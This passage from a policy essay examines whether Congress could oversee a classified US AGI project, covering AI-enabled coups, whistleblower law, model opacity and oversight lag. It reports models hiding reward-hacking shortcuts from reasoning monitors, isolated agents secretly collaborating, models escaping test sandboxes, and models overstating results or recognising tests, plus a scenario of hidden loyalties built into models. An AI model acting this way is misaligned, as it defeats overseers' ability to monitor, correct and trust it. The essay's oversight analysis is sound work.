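Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this kind of check. Even dictators need soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom may refuse an order, work slowly or report what they have seen. If AI could do all their jobs, a leader would no longer need their cooperation. The leader could also have the AI built to obey one person, whereas human loyalty has to be earned and can be lost. The paper mainly warns that a small group could use such systems to seize power, perhaps permanently.

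The argument depends on AI becoming far more capable than it was in April 2025, and on institutions handing their work over to it. The authors expect competition to push institutions to do this. They also think leaders would have respectable reasons to ask for obedient systems. A president legally commands the armed forces, and a manager can truthfully say that extra ethical constraints slow a system down.

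One of their fictional scenarios is set in a government program that takes over frontier AI development in 2030, the nearest equivalent to a classified AGI project. The program's director gradually replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He then has those systems build a hidden loyalty to him into every later model, and outside testers can't find it because no other organization understands the technology as well as the program does.

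In South Korea, soldiers flew to the assembly and broke in through the windows, and their commanders balked only at the next step, when the meaning of the order was unmistakable. An engineer in an AGI project might never receive an order whose meaning is that clear. Someone who prepares training data or adjusts a model's instructions sees one technical task, and secrecy rules may forbid them to ask what it is for. Human staff are therefore a weaker check on a compartmented project than soldiers are on an army in the streets, even before AI replaces any of the staff.

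Replacement would still make exposure less likely, particularly for misconduct that began later. Suppose a project starts with 5,000 people who know what it is doing and lets go half of those remaining each year. Those who leave still know what they saw, so the original secret is no safer. But after three years, only 625 people would be left to witness a new practice. On Grimes's lower estimate, the chance of one of them exposing it within a year is about 0.3%, compared with 2% if all 5,000 had stayed.

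### Whether people or machines could still say no

A national project doesn't have to stay small. It could hire thousands of researchers and let many of them see the results. Forethought recommends that AI projects keep human employees influential even after AI could replace them. It also recommends giving several teams the best AI research tools, so that others could notice if a small group altered a model.

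The project's security officers would want fewer people to know, because every extra researcher who could warn Congress could also spy for China. The formula for leaks applies equally to whistleblowers and spies. Aschenbrenner's plan for a core team of a few hundred people at a secure site reflects that concern. The thousands of builders, electricians and guards around them would make the project's existence harder to hide, but most would know little about its conduct, just as the dial watchers at Oak Ridge knew little about plutonium.

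AI researchers are harder to silence than most employees of secret programs because other companies want to hire them and journalists want to talk to them. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company, even though this put nearly $2 million of his shares at risk. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that the company backed down after press coverage. That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter demanding a "right to warn" the public. Even if the two companies had 10,000 current and former employees between them, more than one in a thousand spoke out that year, which is hundreds of times Grimes's lower rate.

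The comparison is somewhat too favorable to the researchers. They complained about their companies in general terms and revealed no state secrets. They risked money, whereas someone who gives classified information to a newspaper can go to prison for ten years. Researchers would also lose their outside offers if the leading labs merged into the project, since no comparable employer would remain.

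Forethought proposes that researchers use their bargaining power while they have it, by pledging together not to work on certain uses of AI. Its model is the Federation of American Scientists, which veterans of the Manhattan Project founded in 1945 and which supported the 1946 law putting atomic energy under civilian control. Szilard's earlier petition had failed, but these scientists succeeded once the bomb was public and they could argue their case openly. Researchers in a classified project would have to organize before they joined it. Their bargaining power would also shrink as AI took over more of their work.

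One reply is that AI systems themselves could refuse. Forethought suggests training government systems to follow the law as well as instructions (known as law-following AI) and configuring them to alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup. A system that did this reliably could be a better safeguard than human staff, because it would have no career to protect and would be present wherever the work was done.

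But if a system is trained to follow the law, someone must decide whose interpretation it follows. In 2001 the Justice Department issued opinions that the NSA's surveillance program was legal. An AI that deferred to the government's lawyers would have helped with the program, while one that overruled them would have been making constitutional decisions that no one had authorized it to make. *AI-Enabled Coups* acknowledges this difficulty and adds that a system may lack the context to tell whether an action is illegal, and that many dangerous instructions break no law.

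A project's leaders may also have access to versions of the model without the safeguards. Engineers often make such versions for research, and retraining a model for some other purpose can weaken its refusals. Human consciences differ, so one officer may refuse an order that 99 others would obey. A million copies of one model would likely respond almost identically, so whoever found a wording that got past one copy could probably use it on all of them.

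### What whistleblower law covers

No federal statute in force as of August 2026 specifically protected people who report dangers from AI. The protections for someone in a classified AGI project depend mainly on who employs them.

Civilian employees outside the intelligence agencies, including most at the Energy Department, have the strongest protections. The Whistleblower Protection Act bars reprisals for reporting illegality, gross mismanagement, abuse of authority or a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. If the information is classified, they can take it to an inspector general or to the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency that handles such complaints. They can also take it to Congress if the head of an agency outside the intelligence community classified it and it doesn't reveal intelligence sources or methods. An employee who suffers reprisals can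 eventually go to court.

That law excludes the CIA, the NSA and the other intelligence agencies, and the president can exclude other units that mainly do intelligence work. A separate statute protects those agencies' employees and contractors when they report to supervisors, inspectors general or the congressional intelligence committees. But it leaves enforcement to the executive branch and gives employees no right to sue over a reprisal. Moving an AGI project from the Energy Department to the NSA would therefore remove much of its staff's protection, even if their work stayed the same.

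Most people in the proposed projects would work for companies. Federal law protects employees of defense and civilian contractors who report wrongdoing or danger connected with a government contract, but these protections largely exclude contracts with intelligence agencies and give nobody a right to disclose classified information. A Senate bill, the Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act, would protect contractors even when a federal employee orders the reprisal, which could easily happen in a project where officials direct company staff. The House debated the bill on November 30, 2026, and postponed the vote after the floor manager pointed out that there was no quorum, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026).

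Ten days earlier, Trump had made it riskier for the companies themselves to talk to Congress. His executive order, *Protecting the Executive's Privileges and Enhancing Efficiencies in Federal Contracting* (White House, 2026), requires contractors to notify the White House when Congress asks them for information and to follow the White House's instructions on what to withhold. *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says* (Will, 2026) reports that a company that doesn't comply could lose its contracts and its eligibility for new ones. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, called the order "clearly unconstitutional". She also noted that whistleblower law protects people who disclose misconduct to Congress, but doesn't protect a company from losing its contracts for answering a committee's questions.

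In September, the administration was considering a large expansion of secrecy agreements for federal employees as well, according to *Bill would let federal whistleblowers sue if disciplined over violating NDAs* (Wagner, 2026). This would change little for an AGI project, because everyone with a security clearance already signs a lifelong secrecy agreement.

Researchers at AI companies that are not working under a government contract have the least federal protection. Most laws for private employees protect those who report particular kinds of lawbreaking, but many of the dangers that worry AI researchers are legal. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of the OpenAI model that broke out of a cybersecurity test in the summer of 2026 and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who foresaw this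 and warned the government.

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, introduced in the U.S. Senate in May 2025 by three Republicans and three Democrats, would close part of this gap. It would protect AI employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one has broken a law. In June 2026 two of its sponsors proposed nearly the same text, with contractors included, as an amendment to the annual defense bill. California's existing law, SB 53, covers safety warnings only about catastrophic risks, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Late amendments also narrowed which employees qualify, as Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. A state law also could not authorize anyone to reveal federal secrets.

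Even under a good statute, employees would have trouble proving retaliation. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and gave another reason, which she denies. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, and in a classified project the documents that might settle such a dispute could be secret.

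None of the federal laws described here protects someone who gives classified information to the press. The leaks that exposed the NSA's programs came from people without that protection. Prosecutors investigated Thomas Tamm for years before dropping the case, and they charged Snowden, who fled to Russia. Even if Congress strengthened all these laws, an AGI researcher who gave classified evidence to a reporter would still face the same risk as Tamm and Snowden.

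## What overseers could understand

Even if a committee knows that the project exists, and an engineer has come forward or an official has agreed to answer every question, the committee still has to understand the answers. When Senator Jay Rockefeller objected in a 2003 letter that he could not evaluate the NSA's surveillance program, he also admitted that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney".

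An overseer can fail to understand a secret program for three reasons. Officials may withhold the facts, the overseer may lack the training to interpret them, or the program may have built something that its own builders can't explain. Subpoenas and leaks can reveal withheld facts, and a committee can hire experts, but these remedies do little about the third problem, because no document or witness can provide the explanation.

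Secrecy has historically been the main obstacle to overseeing intelligence agencies. Once the Church Committee's staff had the CIA's files on opened mail, or on plots to kill Fidel Castro, they needed no special training to see what was wrong. Expertise mattered more as surveillance became more technical, but someone at the NSA could usually have explained the technology to a senator who took the time to listen. The reforms that followed the committee's work therefore focus on what officials must report, to whom and how soon, on the assumption that the agency knows enough about its own activities to report them accurately.

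AI models are opaque because of how developers make them. Engineers write a training program, which adjusts billions or trillions of weights until the model's answers score well. Nobody chooses the individual weights, and reading them reveals little about how the model will behave in a new situation. Interpretability researchers can find some of the concepts a model uses and trace some of its steps, but they can't yet fully explain how a frontier model works. Developers therefore learn what a model does largely by testing it, as an outsider would.

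### The double black box

National security decisions are among the most important a government makes and the least visible to the public. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia who was a legal adviser at the National Security Council in 2021 and 2022, argues in *The Double Black Box* (2025) that AI makes this problem worse. Her outer box is the classification around military and intelligence decisions, inside which the executive branch has been gaining power. Her inner box is the AI system, whose conclusions are hard to explain even to people who are allowed to see them. Patel (2025), reviewing the book for Lawfare, thinks it amply demonstrates its thesis.

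Secrecy and opaque algorithms hinder oversight more together than separately. When Arkansas used an algorithm to cut disabled people's hours of home care, the people affected knew their hours had been cut. They sued, and their lawyers found mistakes in the algorithm. Outsiders could investigate it because its use wasn't secret. Someone whom an intelligence agency's software has wrongly flagged may never learn that any software was involved. Even government lawyers and inspectors general with access to classified information may have no better idea than anyone else why the software flagged that person.

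Deeks asks how the executive branch can use AI consistently with what she calls public law values, such as acting lawfully and competently and giving reasons for decisions. Her remedies mostly adapt existing institutions. In 2023 she proposed that Congress regulate the riskiest national security uses of AI somewhat as it regulates covert action, requiring high-level approval and notice to legislators. In a 2020 article, she argued that technology companies, state and local governments, and foreign allies can act as "secrecy surrogates", checking the executive on the public's behalf because they see some of what it does.

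Borrowing from the covert action rules would be useful because a president who has signed a finding authorizing a decision can't later blame a subordinate for it. But this mainly addresses the outer box, the secrecy around what officials decide. Officials can accurately state in a finding what they want a system to do without anyone knowing whether the system will do it. Technology companies are more promising as a check on the inner box, the opacity of the AI itself, because they understand AI better than most agencies do. They would lose much of their value as a check if the project absorbed them.

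Opacity would also matter more in an AGI project than in most of the ways agencies use AI today. If an agency uses a model to help choose whom to search at an airport, an overseer can compare the model's choices with what the searches found. An AGI project's main product would be the model itself. To judge whether the project was safe, overseers would have to predict how the model would behave in situations that had not arisen yet.

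### What the surveillance court learned in 2009

Before frontier AI models existed, intelligence overseers had already dealt with a system that its operators did not fully understand. When the surveillance court approved the NSA's bulk collection of phone records in 2006, it required analysts to search only for numbers with a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" of a link to a named terrorist group. The agency's computers also automatically compared each day's new records with an alert list of numbers. The agency told the court that every number on the list met the standard. On January 15, 2009, the Justice Department notified the court that this was wrong. Only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers (about 11%) met it.

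In a sworn declaration quoted by Lawfare, the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, explained the mistake by admitting that "there was never a complete understanding among the key personnel" about what each of them meant by the terms in the agency's report to the court. He also told the court that there was "no single person who had a complete technical understanding" of how the whole system fitted together.

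Judge Reggie Walton responded in an order of March 2, 2009, writing that the misunderstanding "has prevented, for more than two years, both the government and the FISC" (the surveillance court) from taking steps to remedy daily violations. He found that the NSA had broken the rules protecting Americans' records so often that this part of the arrangement "has never functioned effectively". The court needed confidence that officials were doing their utmost to comply, but Walton wrote that it "no longer has such confidence".

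Walton did not accept that ignorance explained everything. Some NSA staff had apparently thought the rule applied only to records already stored in the archive, and not to new ones as they arrived, a reading he wrote "strains credulity". Overseers of an AGI project would also have trouble judging such explanations, because officials who broke a rule could say, sometimes correctly, that nobody had understood the system.

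The court had to renew its approval about every 90 days, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a database of court cases. So by January 2009 judges had approved the system about ten times, even though it did not match its description. The reviews did not reveal the mismatch because each application repeated the same error and the court had no technical staff who could inspect the NSA's computers. In 2013 Walton told The Washington Post that the court could not investigate noncompliance itself and had to rely on the government to give it accurate information.

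Walton let the collection continue but required the NSA to get the court's approval for each number it searched, except in emergencies. The NSA then assembled technical, legal and operational experts to review the whole system. They diagrammed the path the data took and examined each component. They reported in June, and in September the court let the agency choose its own search terms again. That same month the NSA told the court about several more cases of mishandled data, as Homan and Kincaid (2014) recount.

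The system was confusing, but people had designed every part of it, so a team that combined their knowledge could explain nearly all of it within a few months. AI models are opaque in a new way, because a similar team could diagram the software that trains and runs a model without being able to explain what the weights do. Overseers have also heard false accounts from officials who partly believed them, which makes dependence on a secret program harder to remedy. The usual remedy is to find an honest insider, but an honest insider at the NSA in 2008 might have repeated the error.

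An AGI project could have both kinds of problem. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes how a safeguard that Anthropic uses to stop its models from helping people make biological weapons did not run on 133 million exchanges between the models and contractors over eleven months. Overseers could understand this gap without any insight into the model's weights. It resembles the alert list, and a review like the NSA's in 2009 should be able to find such gaps.

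### What developers know about their own models

The best evidence about opacity comes from companies that have let outsiders check their work. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, published several such reviews in 2026. Anthropic claimed in its August risk report that there was little danger of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which act on aims their developers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that this was probably true as of July. But they thought so mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training.

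They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had acknowledged some of the uncertainty. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists as limitations that models might have stronger covert capabilities, and might recognize tests more often, than the company believes.

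Anthropic's argument would be hard to reuse in an AGI project. The strongest reason for thinking the models safe was that they were not very capable, and the project would aim to build models that are.

Developers and their reviewers also have trouble measuring how capable a model is. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to set an upper limit on its abilities. The model did so well that the results gave only a lower limit. METR judged that Mythos 5 was probably in line with the existing trend, partly because of other evidence that Anthropic had shared. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure as they grew.

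In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a staff survey as evidence that its models were far from automating research. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence either way, because the sample was small and people are bad at estimating how much AI helps them. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the company's evidence alone.

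**Google's training error.** Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to find out what a model is doing. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Dragan and Popa described a mistake at Google that made this reasoning less informative. During training, models often learn to take shortcuts, such as writing a program that passes the grading tests without solving the problem. In one training run, Google penalized shortcuts but accidentally applied the penalty to the written reasoning as well.

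The model learned to mention shortcuts less. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's safety report. During training, terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the answers became 26% more common. The proportion of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was improving.

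The run was small and was not part of any model that Google released. Google compared it with a similar run in which the grader had no access to the reasoning. Mentions stayed about constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. So Google understood the effect quite well once it looked. A project that didn't look, or had no second run for comparison, could have reported the 61% drop to its overseers as good news.

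Developers can be wrong about much simpler things than a model's reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI agents meant to be isolated from one another had been communicating and working together. In December OpenAI described its methods for checking its models, including fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behavior. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) also explains where each method falls short.

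Developers can usually predict how a model will do on familiar tasks, and they found several of these problems themselves. But if an overseer asked a project's director whether a new model was safe, the director might not know.

### Why classification makes opacity worse

Secrecy has always kept overseers from learning facts that officials knew. When an AI system is opaque, secrecy also keeps out people who might discover facts about it that nobody knows yet. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR argues that measuring the risk of losing control of AI is an open scientific problem with no settled methods, so evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Other scientists would still have to trust that the evaluators were not lying, but would not have to rely on their judgment on hard questions.

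She expects companies to learn from one another's methods, and outside scientists to bring different incentives, since they would suffer from a catastrophe but gain much less from going fast. Publishing the evidence also lets people judge the reviewers. If a reviewer reports only a verdict, nobody can tell whether the review was any good, and companies could get away with choosing friendly or incompetent reviewers.

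All of these benefits shrink inside a classified project. Reviewers would need security clearances and the project's permission to enter. A small group that the project had approved might share its assumptions, and nobody outside could notice a mistake like the missing survey answer. A second opinion would often have to come from someone who had worked with the first reviewer.

METR's review of the February report also relied on evidence that a classified project would not generate. One reason METR thought Anthropic's model could not automate research was that the model had been public for some time and nobody had reported it doing so. Millions of users had in effect been testing it. Only the project's own staff and a few officials would use a secret model, so an absence of reports would be much weaker evidence.

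Reviewers of companies already work under restrictions, though milder ones. In October Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team has. METR then assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers could share their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said it was protecting information that could help other AI developers speed up their work. This concern is reasonable, and a government would have the same concern about foreign rivals.

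METR was at least free to disclose that there were redactions and describe in general terms what they covered. Senator Ron Wyden did not have that freedom in 2013, when he knew about the bulk collection of phone records.

Governments can bring outside scientists into secret work. JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists, has advised the US government on classified questions since 1960, and the Senate intelligence committee has used a technical advisory group of cleared experts. Such arrangements help a good deal when overseers lack expertise, but less when the AI systems themselves are opaque. A few dozen advisers who meet occasionally can explain known science to a committee more easily than they can solve a research problem that whole laboratories are working on.

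### The case that AI is easier to audit than people

Most of the evidence so far suggests that overseers would understand an AGI project less well than they understood the agencies, but there is a good argument for the opposite view. Investigators of a covert operation have to reconstruct it from memories and papers, and the people involved can lie, forget or destroy the papers. The CIA's director had the agency's files on its mind-control experiments destroyed in 1973, two years before the Church Committee began. During the Iran-Contra affair, Oliver North, a White House aide, shredded documents as investigators closed in. Nobody could rerun either episode to see what would have happened under different orders.

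Because a model can be copied exactly, testers can give the same request to a thousand copies, change one detail, and measure how the answers differ, whereas a witness who has already answered a question can anticipate it the second time. If an official says that a model would refuse to help with an illegal operation, an overseer with a copy can test that claim. Investigators can also compare a model with earlier versions to find out when a behavior first appeared.

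A stored model can even be examined years later with tools that did not exist when its developers built it. Cheng gives the example of Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model that turned out to be unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, which makes the reasoning less reliable as evidence. Nobody knew about this ability when Google released the model, because nobody had yet designed a test for it. Once a test existed, researchers could run it on the old model.

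Models also leave better records than people do. Computers can save everything a model reads and writes, including instructions from officials, who would once have given such orders to subordinates by phone or in person, often leaving no record. If AI did most of the project's work, there would be fewer human witnesses, but much more of the work could be on record. In principle, that could weaken the dependence lesson more than anything else about an AGI project, because overseers could read what officials had asked for instead of relying on the officials' memories.

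AI could help overseers search far more records than people could read. The Church Committee went through about 110,000 documents in 16 months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) described a search of roughly 481 million records of model activity. The company was looking for cases in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected it to the open internet. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million records with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. At a minute per record, one person working full time would have needed about 77 years to read the 9.2 million, and about 4,000 years to read all 481 million.

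The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar or worse severity. It is impressive that such a search was possible at all, but the result is limited evidence of the search's accuracy, because a search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16. Anthropic could learn more about its accuracy by planting fake incidents among the records and counting how many the search finds.

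### What such an audit would need

Overseers would need access to the model and its records, not just a summary by the people they were checking. How much reviewers learn depends heavily on this access. METR's October review of the misalignment claims relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, though it redacted nothing. About two weeks later, after METR staff had seen extensive other material, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) reached a more qualified conclusion on a related question. It agreed that the danger of catastrophe was low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

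Congress could secure access more reliably than METR, which has to be invited, because Congress can make access a condition of funding. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR examine their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning, but the agreement allowed any of the companies to withdraw without the public finding out. A national project could not withdraw from a review required by statute, though officials might still dispute what the statute covered, as they have with covert action.

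The records also have to be complete and honest. Anthropic's first search, in July, covered about 141,000 records and found three of the four incidents. It missed the fourth because the AI agent that gathered the records had overlooked a set of them. The company discovered the omission in August while assembling material for an outside review by METR. If a project has a reason to leave records out, even a clever search of the rest will not reveal the omission.

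Overseers would also have to know that the model they were testing was the one in use. A simple check would be for an inspector to compute a cryptographic hash, a short code derived from a file, for both the test copy and the model on the project's own machines. Changing even one weight produces a different code, so matching codes would show that the weights were the same. This works only if the inspector has access to those machines, and it can't detect instructions or extra software added around the model.

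Even a complete record can mislead. Google's training error made the model write less about its shortcuts, but its answers still contained them. Auditors should therefore give more weight to what a model did than to the reasons it wrote down, and should check whether anyone trained it on its written reasoning. A model that can tell when it is being tested may also behave differently in use, which weakens the advantage of having copies to test.

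The auditors need to be independent of the project. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes how hard this is. METR depends on good relations with the companies, and it admitted that it had sometimes left out unflattering claims that were hard to prove and not very relevant to its conclusions. It also set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. A classified project would have more power over its reviewers than these companies have over METR, because it could influence which reviewers kept their clearances.

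Using AI to read the records creates a similar problem. In Anthropic's search, Claude reviewed the behavior of other Claude models, and the company's August risk report includes a section in which Claude reviews the risk assessment. A model may share the blind spots of the models it reviews, or even be inclined to protect them. Overseers could use a model from a different developer, but if the project's model were far ahead of all others, they would have to choose between a weaker model that might miss things and a stronger one they had no good reason to trust.

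Even with all of this in place, overseers might not get a clear answer. METR's staff saw much of Anthropic's most sensitive evidence on how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and found that they could plausibly interpret a good deal of it in several ways. Anthropic's own researchers were also uncertain. A committee in that position could not determine whether a model was safe, but it would know that the experts couldn't either, so it could be skeptical of a confident assurance from the project's director.

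## Whether oversight could keep pace

A committee can judge an AI model correctly but too late, because the project may have replaced the model by then. Inquiries into secret American programs have usually started years after the conduct they examined, whereas leading AI companies now release new models every few months.

Oversight lag is the time between when a practice starts and when an outside body can act on it. Part of that time passes before outsiders learn of the practice, and the rest passes while they gather evidence or votes, or wait for a court ruling.

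### How long it took to catch the agencies

Official reports give fairly exact dates for two other programs that can be compared with the NSA's. From 1956 the FBI ran COINTELPRO, a secret effort to disrupt domestic political groups, first the Communist Party and later civil rights and antiwar organizations. After September 11, the CIA held terrorism suspects in secret prisons abroad and used waterboarding and other brutal methods on some of them.

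| Program | Start | First major exposure | First binding correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| COINTELPRO | August 1956 | March 1971 (175 months) | April 1976 (236 months) |
| CIA detention | September 2001 | November 2005 (50 months) | December 2005 (51 months) |
| NSA interceptions | October 2001 | December 2005 (50 months) | January 2007 (63 months) |

COINTELPRO came to light because burglars broke into an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and mailed its files to journalists and members of Congress. FBI director J. Edgar Hoover ended the program seven weeks later, but he could have restarted it just as easily. The first binding rules were the attorney general's guidelines of April 1976. The figure of 236 months is, if anything, too low, because the attorney general is the FBI's superior and not an outside overseer.

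For the CIA's program, the lag depends on who counts as able to act. According to the Senate intelligence committee's 2014 report, the agency told the committee's two leaders about its interrogation methods in September 2002, after it had begun using them. It did not brief the full committee until September 2006, hours before President Bush publicly acknowledged the program and after newspapers had reported on the prisons in Eastern Europe. The lag was therefore about 12 months for the two leaders, who had to keep the secret, and 60 months for the rest of the committee.

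The correction in December 2005 was already under way in October, when the Senate voted to ban cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment, so it looks quicker than it was. The vote was largely a response to photographs of abuse at Abu Ghraib, a prison the Army ran in Iraq. Even after the correction, the CIA used some of its interrogation methods on one more detainee in 2007.

Some legal deadlines are far shorter. Officials must put an oral covert action finding in writing within 48 hours and take emergency surveillance to the court within seven days. They can meet these deadlines because the time runs from their own action, which nobody has to discover first. But a deadline helps only if the document covers what matters. The authorization Bush signed on September 17, 2001, six days after the attacks, let the CIA capture and detain suspects but did not mention interrogation.

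### How far a project could get in that time

If an AI project's capability doubles every d months and the oversight lag is L months, capability will have grown by a factor of 2^(L/d) before anyone outside the project can act.

| Oversight lag | Growth if d = 12 months | Growth if d = 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| 4 months | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| 12 months | 2 | 16 |
| 50 months | 18 | about 100,000 |

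The last row uses the time from Bush's first authorization of the NSA program to The New York Times's article. A two-day lag hardly matters at either speed.

The three-month figure comes from a test of how well models plan AI research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) set eight open-ended problems in areas such as choosing training data and making models resist malicious prompts. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran every model's experiments on a single H100 chip. At least two human experts tried each problem with the same coding agent and the same 40 hours of chip time, and the best attempt became the baseline. A model that matched the baseline score in 20 hours of chip time counted as twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Among the leading models,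 this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

Growth of 100,000-fold can't be taken literally. It requires almost 17 doublings, and the new trend has lasted for only about three. A model 100,000 times as efficient as the experts would have to match 40 hours of their experiments with 1.4 seconds of chip time, which is too short to train anything useful. The estimate is also very sensitive to the doubling time, d, whose confidence interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months gives anything from a thousandfold to about 700 million-fold growth over 50 months.

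The same experiment also gives a much lower estimate. When Jaffe and Sherburn ignored computing time and compared only the final scores with the experts', they found a doubling every 14.6 months, or about an 11-fold increase over 50 months, with no acceleration. Recent models reach a good solution much sooner than older ones did, but the quality of the solutions is still improving at the old rate. The final score is probably the better guide for an overseer worried about what a model can do, but efficiency matters more if the worry is how soon the next model will arrive.

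Progress is also fast by other measures. *METR Time Horizons* calculates that the length of the tasks models can complete, measured by how long they take people, has been growing about tenfold a year (doubling every 3.6 months), up from about threefold before 2024. It forecast that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once companies were already spending a large part of their computing power on the training method behind the recent gains.

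The model is therefore more useful for setting a limit on the lag than for forecasting. If overseers want a project to grow by no more than a factor of g before they can act, the lag must be shorter than d × log₂(g). For g = 2, the limit is d, which is about a year at the slow rate and three months at the fast one. None of the lags in the historical table comes close to meeting either limit.

### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

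If AI does more of the research that produces better AI, the doubling time d may shrink. Halving d squares the growth factor, so an 18-fold increase over 50 months would become more than 300-fold.

The most thorough evidence comes from Anthropic. METR estimated in November that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times, and that METR guessed AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, on which models tend to do best. It falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to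 benchmarks.

To double the overall pace of AI progress, researchers would have to work much more than twice as fast. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not part of this assessment, points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that better models come partly from larger training runs, which AI does little to speed up. To double overall progress, researchers would therefore have to find better methods perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding them also requires computing power for experiments. If labor and experiments matter equally, the speed of discovery grows with the square root of the speed of labor, so researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. The easy discoveries also run out sooner, which brings her rough estimate to tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelvefold, although people are poor judges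 of this.

Cotra thinks the acceleration could compound, and that extending the trend would bring superintelligence within a year. That is a long extrapolation from one company's trend, and outsiders can't see the company's key evidence.

An overseer who asked Google whether AI was accelerating its research would have heard different answers less than two months apart. Google's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some parts of the work. On November 29, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*,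 notes that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs without people. Both statements from Google could be accurate, since AI might have helped a great deal without raising progress above its earlier trend, or the effect might have appeared only after the report.

Epoch AI's test of whether models can invent something new gave the most reason for skepticism. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) gave 3,000 hours of chip time each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 and asked them to invent a training technique as good as a recently published human one they had never seen. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and both overstated their results in their write-ups.

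The TasteVal researchers found no invented ideas either, in 540 of the models' submissions. But they also found none in the human experts' submissions, so the result reflects the problems more than the models. Owen and Bye also call recent progress "exceptionally fast", and that pace affected their own test. By the time they finished writing it up, the companies had released newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training. Those models scored better, but the test could no longer measure whether they could have invented the method themselves.

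These findings are consistent with each other if AI has become very good at carrying out and tuning research but is still poor at original ideas. Much of AI research is tuning, so that could be enough to double a company's pace. A government project that used the same tools would probably speed up similarly. Its overseers would be unwise either to plan around a doubling time of three months or to assume that the 2025 pace will continue.

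### Reasons to expect less trouble

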